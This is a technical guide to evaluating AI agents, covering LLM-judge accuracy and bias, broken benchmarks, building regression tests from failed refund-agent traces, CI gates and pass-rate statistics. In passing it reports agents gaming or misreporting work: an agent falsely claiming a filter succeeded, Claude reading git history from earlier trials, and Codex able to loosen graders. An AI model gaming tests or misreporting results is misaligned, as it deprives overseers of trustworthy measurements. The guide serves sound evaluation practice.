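| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rule-based grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts ranked GPT-4o well above Qwen2.5-VL, but both automatic graders reversed the order.

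Judges often accepted an agent's own account of its work. One judge passed a run in which the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. A similar judge might well pass the kettle run with the lost refund, which is a strong reason to check outcomes with code wherever a database records them.

Newer judges have tended to be too strict instead. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several on 292 of the same web runs. Of the runs they passed, 77–89% were real successes, but they passed only 35–65% of all the successful runs. They were given shortened page text without screenshots, which may explain some of the strictness. They were good at spotting repeated actions but poor at spotting unintended side effects, such as an extra purchase. For the refund agent, comparing the database before and after the run would be a safer way to check for side effects.

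The phone-app study by Wang and colleagues covered 931 runs and 30 combinations of model and judging method, whose accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. A simple prompt with screenshots sampled from the whole run did as well as more elaborate methods. The human annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time before discussing their differences, so the best judges were close to the highest accuracy such labels can measure. The judges' confidence ratings didn't help, because they were high for at least 95% of verdicts.

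Combining several verdicts was more useful. With GPT-5-mini, passing a run when at least three of six methods approved it identified 93% of successful runs, and 90% of the runs passed were real successes. Requiring five approvals lowered the first figure to 67% and raised the second to 95%. A team can therefore adjust how strict its grading is by changing the number of approvals required, without needing a better judge.

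Some judges do better. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which also tests phone agents, a judge agreed with human annotators on task success in 97% of 100 sampled runs, possibly because it worked through specific criteria for each task. Accuracy varies so much across these studies that a published figure is a poor guide to how a judge will do on the shop's refusals.

### Judges that favour their own model family

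A judge may give higher scores to output from its own model or a related one. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judges scored service agents that handled customer complaints, and each favoured agents from its own model family. *GAUGE* (2026) measured the effect for a Claude judge at 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, although the ranking of the agents stayed much the same. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persists even with a detailed rubric and is stronger when a judge recognises the output as its own.

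Wang and colleagues found no consistent favouritism by judges towards their own model family when deciding whether phone agents had completed their tasks. The Qwen judge was harsher on failed runs from its own family. The GPT-5-mini judge showed no clear difference across all six methods. With the simple prompt, it was 11 points more likely to pass failed runs from its own family, but the evidence for this is thin. Favouritism may be more likely when judges rate the quality of a reply than when they decide whether a task, such as setting an alarm, was completed.

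Husain and Shankar think it is usually fine to use the same model for the agent and a narrow pass-or-fail judge, as long as the judge agrees with human labels. That is reasonable for tracking a single agent, but riskier when the shop is choosing between agents from two model families and the judge belongs to one of them. The shop can then use a judge from a third family, or measure the judge's error rates on each agent separately, which it should do for any comparison.

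### When the test is at fault

Even a perfect judge can't make a flawed test's scores reliable. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on it. Anthropic reports that the grader had rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. After fixes to the test and a change of harness, the model scored 95%.

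Correcting the grading explains only part of the rise. The leaderboard team's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the new harness drastically outperformed the team's own, especially after corrections to the grading. The news site aigazine puts the score with the new harness at 78% under automatic grading and 95% after people reviewed the results. If these figures are right, the harness accounts for about 36 points of the increase and the review for 17.

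τ²-bench failed the same model for using a loophole in an airline's policy. Whether that was wrong depends on the airline, which should accept the answer as correct if it is happy with the result and close the loophole if it isn't. Someone with authority over the policy has to decide, because comparing the model's answer with the written one doesn't show whether the airline would allow the loophole.

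A faulty test can also reward the wrong model. In some tasks, METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, told agents to reach a certain score but passed only those that exceeded it. Anthropic points out that this penalised models for following the instructions.

In another case, described in Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, Anthropic engineer Marius Buleandra tested a new model as a data analyst, and it beat its predecessor by nine points. Before reporting the gain, he read the traces and found that the new model habitually added a LIMIT clause to its database queries, which caps the number of rows they return. This happened to avoid a defect in the test's harness, and much of the gain disappeared once he fixed the defect. Comparing the grader with an expert might not have exposed the problem, because the new model's answers may really have been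 better under those conditions. To find this kind of fault, someone has to read the traces behind a change in score, even when the score improves.

### Changing the judge without losing the history

If the shop's judge runs on GPT-5, the shop has to replace it by the same December deadline as the agent. Suppose the new judge catches 90% of unexplained refusals instead of 80% and raises false alarms on 2% of good runs instead of 5%. The share of flagged runs then falls from 12% to 10.2%, so the agent appears to have improved even though its true failure rate is still 9.3%.

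The shop can't fix the chart by adding 1.8 points to every new result, because the gap between the judges depends on the failure rate. If 30% of refusals were unexplained, the old judge would flag 27.5% and the new one 28.4%, so adding 1.8 points would widen the gap.

Re-grading old runs is more reliable. It takes four steps:

1. Run the new judge on the existing expert-labelled test set to measure its catch and false-alarm rates. The labels are still good if the definition of failure hasn't changed.
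2. Draw a random sample of stored runs from each past month and grade them with the new judge.
3. Compare the new verdicts with the old ones, and have the expert settle a sample of the disagreements.
4. Redraw the history from the new verdicts, with the correction applied, and mark the date of the change.

Some disagreement is noise. When *GAUGE* ran one judge five times on the same agents, the correlation between its rankings averaged 0.74, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Two good judges will also differ on some runs. *iPrefBench* re-graded all the runs in its main results with a second judge, which agreed with the first on task success 96.4% of the time. Even with agreement this close, the remaining 3.6% could hide a real one-point change in the agent or produce a false one.

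The shop can re-grade old traces only if it has kept them, including the message text and the final database state. Arize recommends versioning the judge's model, prompt, rubric and output format together, since changing any of them can shift the scores. Storing that version with every verdict lets the shop tell which judge produced each point on the chart. If the shop changes the rubric because its idea of a good refusal has changed, the expert has to relabel the test set first.

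## Building a version-controlled test set from observed failures

Failed runs from error analysis are a good source of requests for comparing two versions of an agent. Each test case needs to include the customer's message, the orders the agent can look up, the policy it must follow and the standard it must meet, so that both versions are tested under the same conditions.

### From a failed trace to a test case

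Suppose a customer asked the shop's agent when a parcel would arrive, then wrote that the kettle from order 4417 had arrived broken. The customer added that they had given the identity code to a colleague the day before. Shop policy requires an identity check in the same conversation, but the agent accepted the customer's claim, skipped `verify_identity` and refunded $38.

The team starts by cutting the conversation down to the simplest version that still fails. *AI Evals* gives the example of a shopping bot that states the wrong return policy on the fourth turn. If the bot also answers incorrectly when asked about the return window in a single direct question, the test doesn't need the earlier turns. In the kettle case, the team removes the question about the parcel, and the agent still skips the check. When the team also removes the remark about the colleague, the agent behaves correctly,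 so the team keeps the remark in the test and leaves out the parcel question.

Some failures depend on a long conversation. For these, Husain and Shankar suggest N−1 testing, which gives the agent all but the last turn of a real conversation and tests what it does next. A second model can play the customer instead, which is more flexible but less realistic.

Next, the team freezes everything the agent will look up. The shop's real database now shows a refund on order 4417, so an agent using it today would be right to refuse another. The test needs its own small database that shows a delivered kettle, a price of $38 and no refund. It also needs a fixed date, or the order will eventually fall outside the return window. The team replaces the live services with stand-ins, so `verify_identity` always returns a match and `issue_refund` writes to the test database without moving any money.

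Every trial should start from a fresh copy of this environment. If a refund from an earlier trial stayed in the database, the grader could pass an agent that had done nothing. In Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the git history from previous trials.

The team then writes the criterion. Anthropic's standard is that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict and be able to pass the task themselves. "Every refund comes after a successful identity check in the same conversation" meets this standard. "The agent handles the refund securely" is too vague, because one expert might accept yesterday's code and another might not.

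The agent also has to be told the rule. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found a task that asked for a script without naming a file path, while the tests assumed a particular one, so an agent could follow the instructions and still fail. If the shop's instructions don't say that a check must take place in the same conversation, the team should correct them first. That may fix the problem, but the test takes so little effort to run that it is worth keeping in case the failure comes back.

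Each task also needs a reference solution, a run known to pass all the graders. Here, the agent looks up the order, verifies the customer, refunds $38 and reports the refund. Grading this run shows that the task is solvable and that the graders accept correct work. The team should also grade an empty run, because a grader that checks only for unverified refunds would pass an agent that ignored the customer.

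Finally, the team runs several trials to confirm that the old agent fails and a corrected one passes. If the old agent skips the check in 30% of runs, one trial has a 70% chance of missing the problem, but ten trials have less than a 3% chance. Showing that the repair worked is harder, because an agent that still skipped the check in 5% of runs would have a 60% chance of passing ten trials in a row. If no agent ever passes, the task is probably broken. Anthropic treats a 0% pass rate over many trials of a frontier model as a reason to recheck the task and its graders.

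The finished test might look like this, although each testing tool has its own field names:

```yaml
id: refund-code-given-yesterday
suite: capability
message: >
  The kettle from order 4417 arrived broken. I already gave
  your colleague the code yesterday, so please just refund me.
start:
  date: 2026-05-12
  database: fixtures/order-4417.sql   # kettle, $38.00, no refund
  tools:
    verify_identity: always_match
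    issue_refund: write_to_test_database
graders:
  - code: graders/one_refund.py       # order 4417, $38.00
  - code: graders/check_before_refund.py
reference: solutions/refund-code-given-yesterday.json
trials: 10
```

The file has no judge because code can answer both questions. Anthropic's refund test has more graders, but only to show what is available. A test made from one failure is easier to interpret if it checks mainly for that failure. The team would also need to replace a real customer's words and order number before storing them.

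### What a score depends on

A pass rate describes a particular agent on a particular test, and a change in any of five things can move it:

| What to version | In the kettle test | How a change could move the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Message, criterion, reference solution | Removing hard tasks raises the pass rate |
| Environment | Test database, date, stand-in tools | A leftover refund lets an idle agent pass |
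| Graders | Code for the two checks | A stricter rule fails runs that used to pass |
| Harness | Prompt, tool definitions, routing | New instructions change what the agent does |
| Model identifier | Dated name of the model release | A general name starts pointing to a newer model |

Suppose an agent passes 42 of 50 tasks, or 84%. If someone deletes three failed tasks as unrealistic, the same agent scores 42 out of 47, or 89%. The deletion may have been right, but anyone who compares the two percentages will see an improvement even though the agent hasn't changed. The jump in Claude Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench score also came from changes to the grading and the harness.

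The simplest way to keep the tasks, fixtures, graders and prompts together is to store them in the same Git repository as the agent's code, so that a single commit identifies the exact versions behind a result. Husain and Shankar prefer to keep prompts there because the team then reviews and releases them along with the code. Many vendors offer separate tools for managing prompts, which are easier for non-programmers to use, but these tools can't easily run the rest of the application. That makes them a poor place to test an agent that depends on its own tools.

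The model stays with its provider, so the team can't store it in Git. It can only record the model's identifier, which it should take from both the request and the response. In OpenAI's guide to its Evals product, a sample result for a run that passed all three test cases names the model as `gpt-4.1`, but its usage record names `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. This may be a mistake in the documentation, but a team with a record like it couldn't tell which model had produced the score.

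Even with the correct model identifier, a team can rerun a test only while the provider still offers the model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* list gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for `gpt-4-0613` and more than a dozen other models. After a shutdown, most teams can't run the old agent on a new test. Before the shutdown, a team should therefore run its full test set on the old and new models side by side, keep the traces, and confirm that the old agent fails each new test.

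### Choosing the tasks

Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures. A small set is enough at first because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. On 40 tasks, a rise from 20 passes to 30 is unlikely to be luck, but a rise from 34 to 36 could easily be. A mature agent needs a larger, harder set because its improvements are smaller. Anthropic also warns that starting late makes the work harder, because the team has to infer its success criteria from a live system.

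A team that hasn't launched can start with the checks it already does by hand before each release. After launch, it can add failures from its bug tracker and support queue, beginning with those that harm users most. Some failures don't justify an automated test. Husain and Shankar advise correcting obvious gaps in the prompt first and saving LLM judges for problems that persist, because each judge needs expert labels and regular maintenance. The kettle test needs neither, so the shop can run many like it.

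A test set made only of failures can lead developers to overcorrect the agent. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its Claude app, it included questions that needed a search, such as the weather, and questions the model could answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Testing only the first kind could have produced a model that searched for almost everything. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests.

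The shop has the same problem. After the repair, the agent might demand an identity code from someone who only wants to know the shop's opening hours. It might also become so suspicious that it refuses genuine refunds. For the kettle failure, a balanced set could include:

- a general question that needs no identity check
- a customer whose code doesn't match, where no refund should follow
- a verified customer who is entitled to a refund and should get one without further questions

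The last case is especially important. An agent that refused every refund would pass a test set made up entirely of impostors.

The team should hide some tasks from whoever is improving the agent. A developer who reads the kettle trace might add an instruction to ignore customers who claim to have given a colleague the code. The agent would then pass the kettle test but might still believe a customer who claimed to have shown a passport in the shop. A judge needs a held-out test set for the same reason. The shop could write several variants of each failure, use some for development and keep the others for a final check. Both groups should cover different failures, but near copies of a single task shouldn't be split between them, because passing a near copy of a development task is weak evidence that a fix works more widely. Once a developer has studied a held-out task to fix the agent's failure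 on it, the team should move that task to the development set and write a replacement.

Holding out tasks from a small test set gives a coarse final score. If a team reserves ten of its 30 tasks, each one is worth ten percentage points. A small team might do better to develop on all its tasks and use next month's failures as the held-out set. A coding agent that edits the harness can usually read any file in the repository, so held-out tasks should be stored where it can't access them.

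### From capability suite to regression suite

The agent fails the kettle test when the team adds it, so the test belongs in the capability suite, a set of tasks the agent often fails, which the team uses to measure improvement. Once the agent passes reliably, the test moves to the regression suite, which the team uses to check whether the agent has lost an ability. Anthropic expects a capability suite to start with a low pass rate and a regression suite to stay close to 100%.

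*AI Evals* says that a team passing 100% of its tests probably isn't challenging its system enough, and that a 70% pass rate may be more meaningful. That is good advice for a capability suite, but in a regression suite, a 70% pass rate would mean that the agent now fails 30% of the tests it used to pass.

Combining the two suites into one score can hide exactly this kind of loss:

| | Regression suite | Capability suite | Combined |
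|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 30 of 30 | 6 of 20 | 36 of 50 (72%) |
| New version | 27 of 30 | 10 of 20 | 37 of 50 (74%) |

A new version of an agent can raise the combined score even if it breaks three things that used to work. Descript, a company whose agent edits videos, runs separate test suites for measuring quality and for detecting regressions.

A capability suite is saturated when the agent passes every solvable task, after which the suite can't show further improvement. Qodo, a code-review startup, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests gave the model one attempt at short coding problems and missed the model's gains on longer work. Qodo then built tests in which the model worked as an agent, and these gave it a much clearer picture. If the shop's suite became saturated, it would need harder refund cases, such as an order paid for with two cards or a gift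 that the recipient wants to return.

Tasks also go out of date. If the shop shortens its return window from 30 days to 14, some expected answers become wrong, and the team has to correct them in the same commit that changes the policy. If the shop stops selling gift cards, it can retire the gift-card tasks.

Deciding what to do with a test that always passes is harder. Husain and Shankar weigh the test's cost against how serious a failure would be. For example, a code check that a contact was saved correctly can run on every change even if it always passes, because it costs almost nothing. If an expensive judge of general answer quality also always passes, they would retire it or run it about every two weeks. They would keep an equally expensive judge that checks whether a legal assistant leaks confidential information, because a single leak could be very damaging, and would try to make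 its tasks harder. By the same reasoning, the shop should keep the kettle test indefinitely.

Each time the team adds or retires a task, new scores become harder to compare with old ones. To compare scores over a few months, the team can count only the tasks in both versions of the set, or rerun the old agent on the new set. For longer periods, Husain and Shankar recommend adding product measures that don't depend on the test set, such as the share of customers who leave.

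Someone has to own this upkeep. Anthropic tried several arrangements and found that it worked best to have a dedicated team run the shared infrastructure while product teams and subject experts contributed most of the tasks. It encourages product managers and salespeople to submit tasks with the help of a coding agent. In the shop, the person who handles disputed refunds probably knows better than the programmers what the next test should be.

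### Tax AI: corrections that become tests

Writing tests one trace at a time is slow, but some products can collect much of the material automatically because experts already correct the agent's work. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes one such product, Tax AI, which drafts US tax returns for accountants at Crete, a network of more than 30 accounting firms. OpenAI built it with Thrive Holdings, which owns and operates businesses including Crete.

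An accountant uploads a client's documents, Tax AI drafts the return, and the accountant corrects and files it. The system records what Tax AI proposed, what the accountant changed and what was filed. Comparing the draft with the filed return gives a row for each field with the predicted value, the expected value and a flag for whether the difference looks like something to fix.

Many differences aren't errors by the agent. An accountant may prefer another way of entering a figure, the tax software may have carried a value over from last year, or someone may have changed it at a later stage. Accountants helped the developers tell these cases apart. Grouping similar rows then separated recurring failures from the other differences. For example, Tax AI kept missing "fair rental days", a rental property field that accountants reliably filled in.

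After people have reviewed a group like this, it becomes a targeted eval containing representative client documents and the correct outputs. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses the eval to look for the cause. The system might have no place for the field, read the wrong document, or lose the value on its way to the tax software. Codex makes a change, reruns the targeted eval and a wider regression suite, and submits the change to an engineer for review. Ambiguous cases go back to the product team.

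Codex can read but not change the production trace and the filed return. In the example task folder, however, it can edit the test data and graders, and the possible repairs include adjusting a grader that counts noise as failure. Such an adjustment may be correct, but loosening a grader is also the easiest way to make a test pass. An engineer should review grader changes separately from product changes, and regrade the old version's output with the new grader to see how much of the gain comes from the grader.

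Tax AI processed 7,000 returns in the 2026 tax season. At launch, a quarter of the returns had at least 75% of their fields right, and six weeks later 86% did. Rental properties took about six weeks and substantial oversight by engineers to reach 90% precision (the share of extracted values that were right) and 90% recall (the share of required values that the system found). Srinivasan and colleagues also report that accuracy reached up to 97%, accountants' preparation time fell by about a third and throughput rose by about 50%. The last two figures may describe the same gain, since an accountant who spends a third less time on each return can complete 50% more of them.

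The system clearly improved, even as it took on harder returns, which should have lowered its scores. Srinivasan and colleagues report no control group, so it is unknown how much the loop contributed. Engineers were also working on the product directly, and accountants may have learned which documents to upload. Running the launch version on returns from the sixth week would have separated the effect of changes in the software from the effect of changes in its users, but it would not have shown how much of the software's improvement came from the loop rather than the engineers.

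The filed return is also an imperfect answer key. If an accountant misses an error in the draft, the error stays in the filed return and the comparison counts the wrong value as correct. The shop would have the same problem if it treated every refund that staff didn't change as correct.

### Tests written by a model

A smaller example from May 2026 also automates writing the tests. In OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex*, an agent answers five questions about an invented company that a buyer might acquire. The guide adds simulated human comments and real comments from a model. A model then turns the traces and comments into five tests, and a program called HALO ranks possible harness changes for Codex to make.

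All five tests passed, but they graded stored answers that the model had seen when it wrote the tests, so the example doesn't show that any of the tests can catch a failure. The guide explains that a developer has to replace the stored answers with live runs to test a changed agent.

One of the tests also contains a mistake that an expert should have caught. According to the simulated reviewer, the agent should mention the company's "rising burn", meaning that its rate of cash spending is increasing. The company's files give a single figure, $2.9 million a month, and nothing to suggest that it is rising. The generated test still describes the burn as "material/rising" in its expected behaviour, so a strict judge could fail an agent for sticking to the evidence. OpenAI advises checking generated tests before relying on them, and this mistake shows why the check should include the source documents.

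### When the testing platform closes

Teams that kept their tests on OpenAI's Evals platform had to move them in 2026, after OpenAI announced on 3 June that it was closing the product. Existing tests were to become read-only on 31 October, and the dashboard and API were to shut down on 30 November. OpenAI set the same final date for its reusable prompts, so a team that stored both with OpenAI had to move its tests and part of its harness together.

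*OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026), published on 1 December, described the closure as scheduled for the previous day. After that deadline, OpenAI's migration guide still said the company was winding the product down. These sources don't establish whether OpenAI switched the service off on time, but teams can't count on finding their tests there now.

In that guide, OpenAI (2026) recommends Promptfoo, an open-source tool that runs tests from a configuration file. A team can keep the file beside its code and run the tests on its own computers. Moving a test means recreating its prompts, cases and graders by hand. This is easy for the example in OpenAI's Evals documentation, in which a model sorts support tickets into three categories and a grader compares each answer with a label. Tests that use a judge take more work, because the judge may behave differently in its new setting, and OpenAI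 advises validating it again before using it to detect regressions. A team can do that in an afternoon if it has kept its expert-labelled examples. Otherwise, it has to start labelling again.

Exporting results doesn't preserve the tests. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, cboisen couldn't find the button that the guide was said to mention for exporting a runnable Promptfoo configuration. Another user explained that the platform's export file held only the results of a completed run, which wasn't enough to run the test again. Old results are still worth keeping as a baseline. The best time to compare the two systems was before the platform closed, when a team could run the same agent through both and investigate any test where the results differed.

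Promptfoo is not independent of OpenAI either, since OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was acquiring the company. Promptfoo has promised to maintain the open-source tool and keep supporting models from many providers. It may well keep that promise, and anyone can keep a copy of the open-source software, but the configuration format is specific to Promptfoo. If the shop keeps its messages, test databases, grader code and expert labels in ordinary files, it can change tools by rewriting only the layer that connects those files to the tool.

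## Running the test set on every change

A team that keeps its tests in ordinary files can run them automatically through continuous integration (CI), the practice of building and testing software each time a developer submits a change. A CI gate blocks the change if the test results fall below a set threshold. Gates work well for ordinary software, where the same code nearly always gives the same result. An unchanged agent can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next, so its gate has to allow for random variation.

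### From commit to verdict

Suppose a developer at the shop edits the refund agent's prompt to say that an identity code from an earlier conversation doesn't count. When the developer commits the edit to the shared repository, CI goes through six steps:

1. It builds the agent from that commit's code, prompt and tool definitions, with stand-ins for the payment and email services. It records the commit, the dated name of the model, and the versions of the tasks and graders.
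2. It starts a clean environment for each trial, with a new copy of the test database and a fixed date.
3. It runs the trials, many at a time, with a limit on how long each can take. It saves every trace and the final state of every database.
4. It grades the trials, using code where possible and judges for the rest.
5. It compares the results with a baseline, usually the version now in use, on the same tasks with the same graders.
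6. It passes or blocks the change, and lists the tasks whose results changed, with links to their traces.

Grading needs a third result besides pass and fail, because some trials crash for reasons unrelated to the agent. Suppose 40 of 50 trials pass, two fail and eight crash. The pass rate is 95% if the team drops the crashed trials and 80% if it counts them as failures. CI should rerun the crashed trials, and it shouldn't mark the change as passed or failed if many still have no result. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that because of infrastructure trouble, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks. That leaves 4.6 percentage points of the full score unknown.

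Langfuse, which makes software for recording and testing agents, publishes sample code for a CI gate. The script runs the agent on a dataset and calculates the share of answers that contain the expected words. If the share is below 0.9, it raises a `RegressionError`, which fails the job and posts the scores as a comment on the proposed change. A team can also pin the dataset's version.

A team would have to adapt the sample before relying on it. It uses an LLM to judge politeness, but the verdicts don't count towards the threshold, so a rude agent could pass. The sample dataset has only two questions, so a threshold of 0.9 requires both answers to be right.

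Langfuse recommends testing the gate by breaking the prompt on purpose and confirming that CI blocks the change. The shop could delete the instruction about identity checks, for example. It should also make sure that CI isn't reusing saved answers. The command in OpenAI's guide to moving tests to Promptfoo prevents this by turning the cache off.

### How much to run, and when

Running every test on every commit would be slow and expensive, so teams usually run a few cheap tests often and the full set rarely. Suppose one trial of the refund agent takes 40 seconds and costs five cents, and grading it with a judge adds a cent. The shop's schedule might look like this:

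| When | What runs | Trials | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every commit | 30 regression tasks, once each, code graders only | 30 | $1.50 | 2 minutes, 10 at a time |
| Before a change joins the main version | 100 regression tasks, three times each, with judges | 300 | $18 | 10 minutes, 20 at a time |
| Before a release or a new model | 300 tasks from both suites, ten times each, on the old and new versions | 6,000 | $360 | 80 minutes, 50 at a time |

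This schedule costs $3,120 a month with 400 commits, 60 merged changes and four releases. Running the largest test on every commit would cost $144,000.

Coding agents cost more to test because their runs are longer. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) used 25.58 billion tokens on 60,000 runs, or about 426,000 tokens per run. At $1 per million tokens, running such an agent once on each of 500 tasks would cost about $213.

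Some of the most useful checks don't need a model. If the refund tool has a guardrail that rejects requests without an identity check, an ordinary software test can confirm on every commit that the guardrail works. Releases, which are less frequent than commits, need a human reader as well as a score. *AI Evals* recommends spending 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs after any significant change, even if a team has no automated tests.

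Anthropic points out that a fixed set of tasks lets a team track delays, token use, cost per task and error rates as well as pass rates. If a new prompt leaves the pass rate at 98% but doubles the number of tool calls, the shop will probably want to know before it is billed for the extra calls.

CI normally starts when someone commits a change, but a model provider can switch the model behind a general name without a commit from the shop. So the shop should also run its regression suite on the released agent every day. If the score falls on a day when nobody has changed the agent or its tests, the cause is either chance or something outside the shop's control.

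### Why identical runs give different results

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much coding agents' scores vary by chance. They tested three models with two harnesses and at two temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token), and ran each combination ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of each combination's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% with the same harness and settings.

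Even at temperature zero, where a model should in theory choose the most likely token every time, rounding errors and the way servers group requests can change its choice. In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens about a bug in Django, a web framework, then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

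A lower temperature can also change how good the agent is. One model's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% when Bjarnason and colleagues reduced its temperature from one to zero. A team should therefore test its agent at the temperature customers get, even if a lower temperature would make the results a little more consistent.

### pass@k and pass^k

An agent's pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds, and its pass^k is the chance that all of them do. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a pass@3 of 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, but a pass^3 of only about 42%.

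The right measure depends on how much harm a failed attempt does. A programmer can ask a coding agent for three solutions and keep one that passes the software's tests, so pass@3 is a reasonable measure of what the programmer gets. The refund agent has one chance with each customer, and the shop can't easily recover money it has paid to an impostor, so pass^k is more relevant.

To estimate either measure, a team can run n trials of a task, count the c successes, and average over every possible group of k trials:

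pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If a task passes seven of ten trials, pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%, and pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%. Cubing 0.7 would give 34% for pass^3, but this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the same formula for pass@k and notes that it is unbiased, meaning right on average. The paper also warns that a high pass@k doesn't predict how good the agent would become after more training.

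The team should calculate these figures for each task and then average them, because agents with the same pass rate can differ widely in consistency. If an agent passes each task 75% of the time, its pass^3 is 42%. If it always passes half the tasks and passes each of the others 50% of the time, its average pass rate is still 75%, but its pass^3 is 56%. Most of the work needed on the second agent is on the half of the tasks it sometimes fails.

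Real agents show the same unevenness. Devstral 2, the strongest model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, had a pass rate of 63.5% with one harness. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^5 would have been about 10%, but it was 49.1%. Its pass@5 was 76.2%, so it would typically fail almost a quarter of the tasks five times in a row.

### How far to trust a pass rate

In 2024 Miller set out the statistics for language-model tests, including error bars, paired comparisons and sample-size planning. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which repeated a single coding task 52 times for each pairing it compared, uses Miller's approximations. The simplest of these tools is the standard error, which measures how far a pass rate typically strays from its true value. For n independent tasks with one trial each, it is

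standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the pass rate. If the refund agent passes 40 of 50 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 5.7 points. The 95% confidence interval is roughly twice that in each direction, from 69% to 91%.

The standard error formula fails for pass rates near 100%, which a regression suite should have. If an agent passes all 50 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though an agent that fails nearly 6% of the time has about a one-in-20 chance of passing all 50.

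Repeated trials of a task add less information than the same number of independent results. If the shop runs each of its 50 tasks ten times and treats the 500 results as independent, the formula gives a standard error of 1.8 points. But if 40 of the tasks always pass and ten always fail, the repeats add nothing, and the standard error for refund requests in general is still 5.7 points. Statisticians call related results like these clustered. To allow for clustering, the shop can simply average the trials of each task first, then calculate the standard error from the 50 averages. The five variants of the kettle complaint also form a cluster, so the shop should average them together too.

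The repeats do help measure how the agent performs on these particular 50 tasks. That is often enough for a gate, because it compares two versions on the same tasks. The shop needs more tasks, not more trials, to learn about requests it hasn't tested.

### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

Some tasks are harder than others, and a paired comparison stops those differences from blurring the result. It matches each task's result under the old version with its result under the new one. Suppose both versions attempt 1,000 tasks once each:

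| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 735 | 65 |
| Old version fails | 35 | 165 |

The pass rate has fallen from 80% to 77%. If the shop compared only the totals, the 95% interval for the change would run from −6.6 points to +0.6, which includes zero. The paired interval, which compares the two versions task by task, runs from about −5 to −1. It is narrower because it depends on the 100 tasks whose result changed, and 65 of those changed for the worse. If both versions were equally good, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

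A team can use the same idea to work out how many tasks it needs before it runs anything. It has to choose a significance level, which is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the power, which is the chance of detecting a real change of a given size. For a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%, the number of tasks is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

where d is the change to detect and V measures how much the results vary. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

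Without pairing, detecting a drop from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 independent trials per version, because V is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23, or 0.337. Claude Code's usual tests missed a drop of about this size in April 2026. With pairing, V is the share of tasks whose result differs between versions, minus d². If 10% differ, V is 0.10 − 0.03², or 0.099, and the test needs about 860 tasks. If the gate only has to detect drops, a one-sided test reduces the number needed by about a fifth.

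The 10% is an assumption that the shop should check by running the old version twice. If every task had the same 80% chance of passing, two runs of an identical agent would give different results on 32% of tasks, and pairing would save nothing. Pairing helps when most tasks nearly always pass or nearly always fail.

Few companies have 860 tasks for a refund agent. With 100 tasks and one trial of each, the shop can detect only a large fall. If ten results changed, at least nine would have to be losses for the fall to be significant at the 5% level. Running each of the 100 tasks about nine times would give roughly the precision of 860 pairs if most of the disagreement between the two versions is due to chance. The answer would apply only to those 100 tasks, however. Bjarnason and colleagues reach similar numbers for coding agents. On 500 tasks with a typical amount of variation, detecting a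 two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each version, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

One run of each version can mislead even when the statistical test is correct. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a small p-value describes the two observed runs and doesn't establish that the two methods differ. The risk is greatest when something affects a whole run. If the model provider's servers are slow while the new version is being tested, dozens of tasks may time out together, and the statistical test will count each one as separate evidence. Running both versions at the same time and repeating the comparison on another day makes this mistake much less likely.

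### Gates that block an unchanged agent

A regression suite should pass almost every time, but requiring a 100% pass rate would block many harmless changes. Suppose the suite has 100 tasks and the agent passes each one 99% of the time. The probability that it passes all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the requirement would block 63% of changes that make no difference. Developers will soon learn to rerun the suite until it passes, and they will do the same when the agent is really broken.

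Lowering the threshold to 97% solves that problem but creates another. Here is how often four rules would block a change, if the agent passes every other task 99% of the time:

| Rule | Nothing has changed | One task now always fails | One task now fails half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block if any task fails | 63% | 100% | 82% |
| Block if four or more tasks fail | 2% | 8% | 5% |
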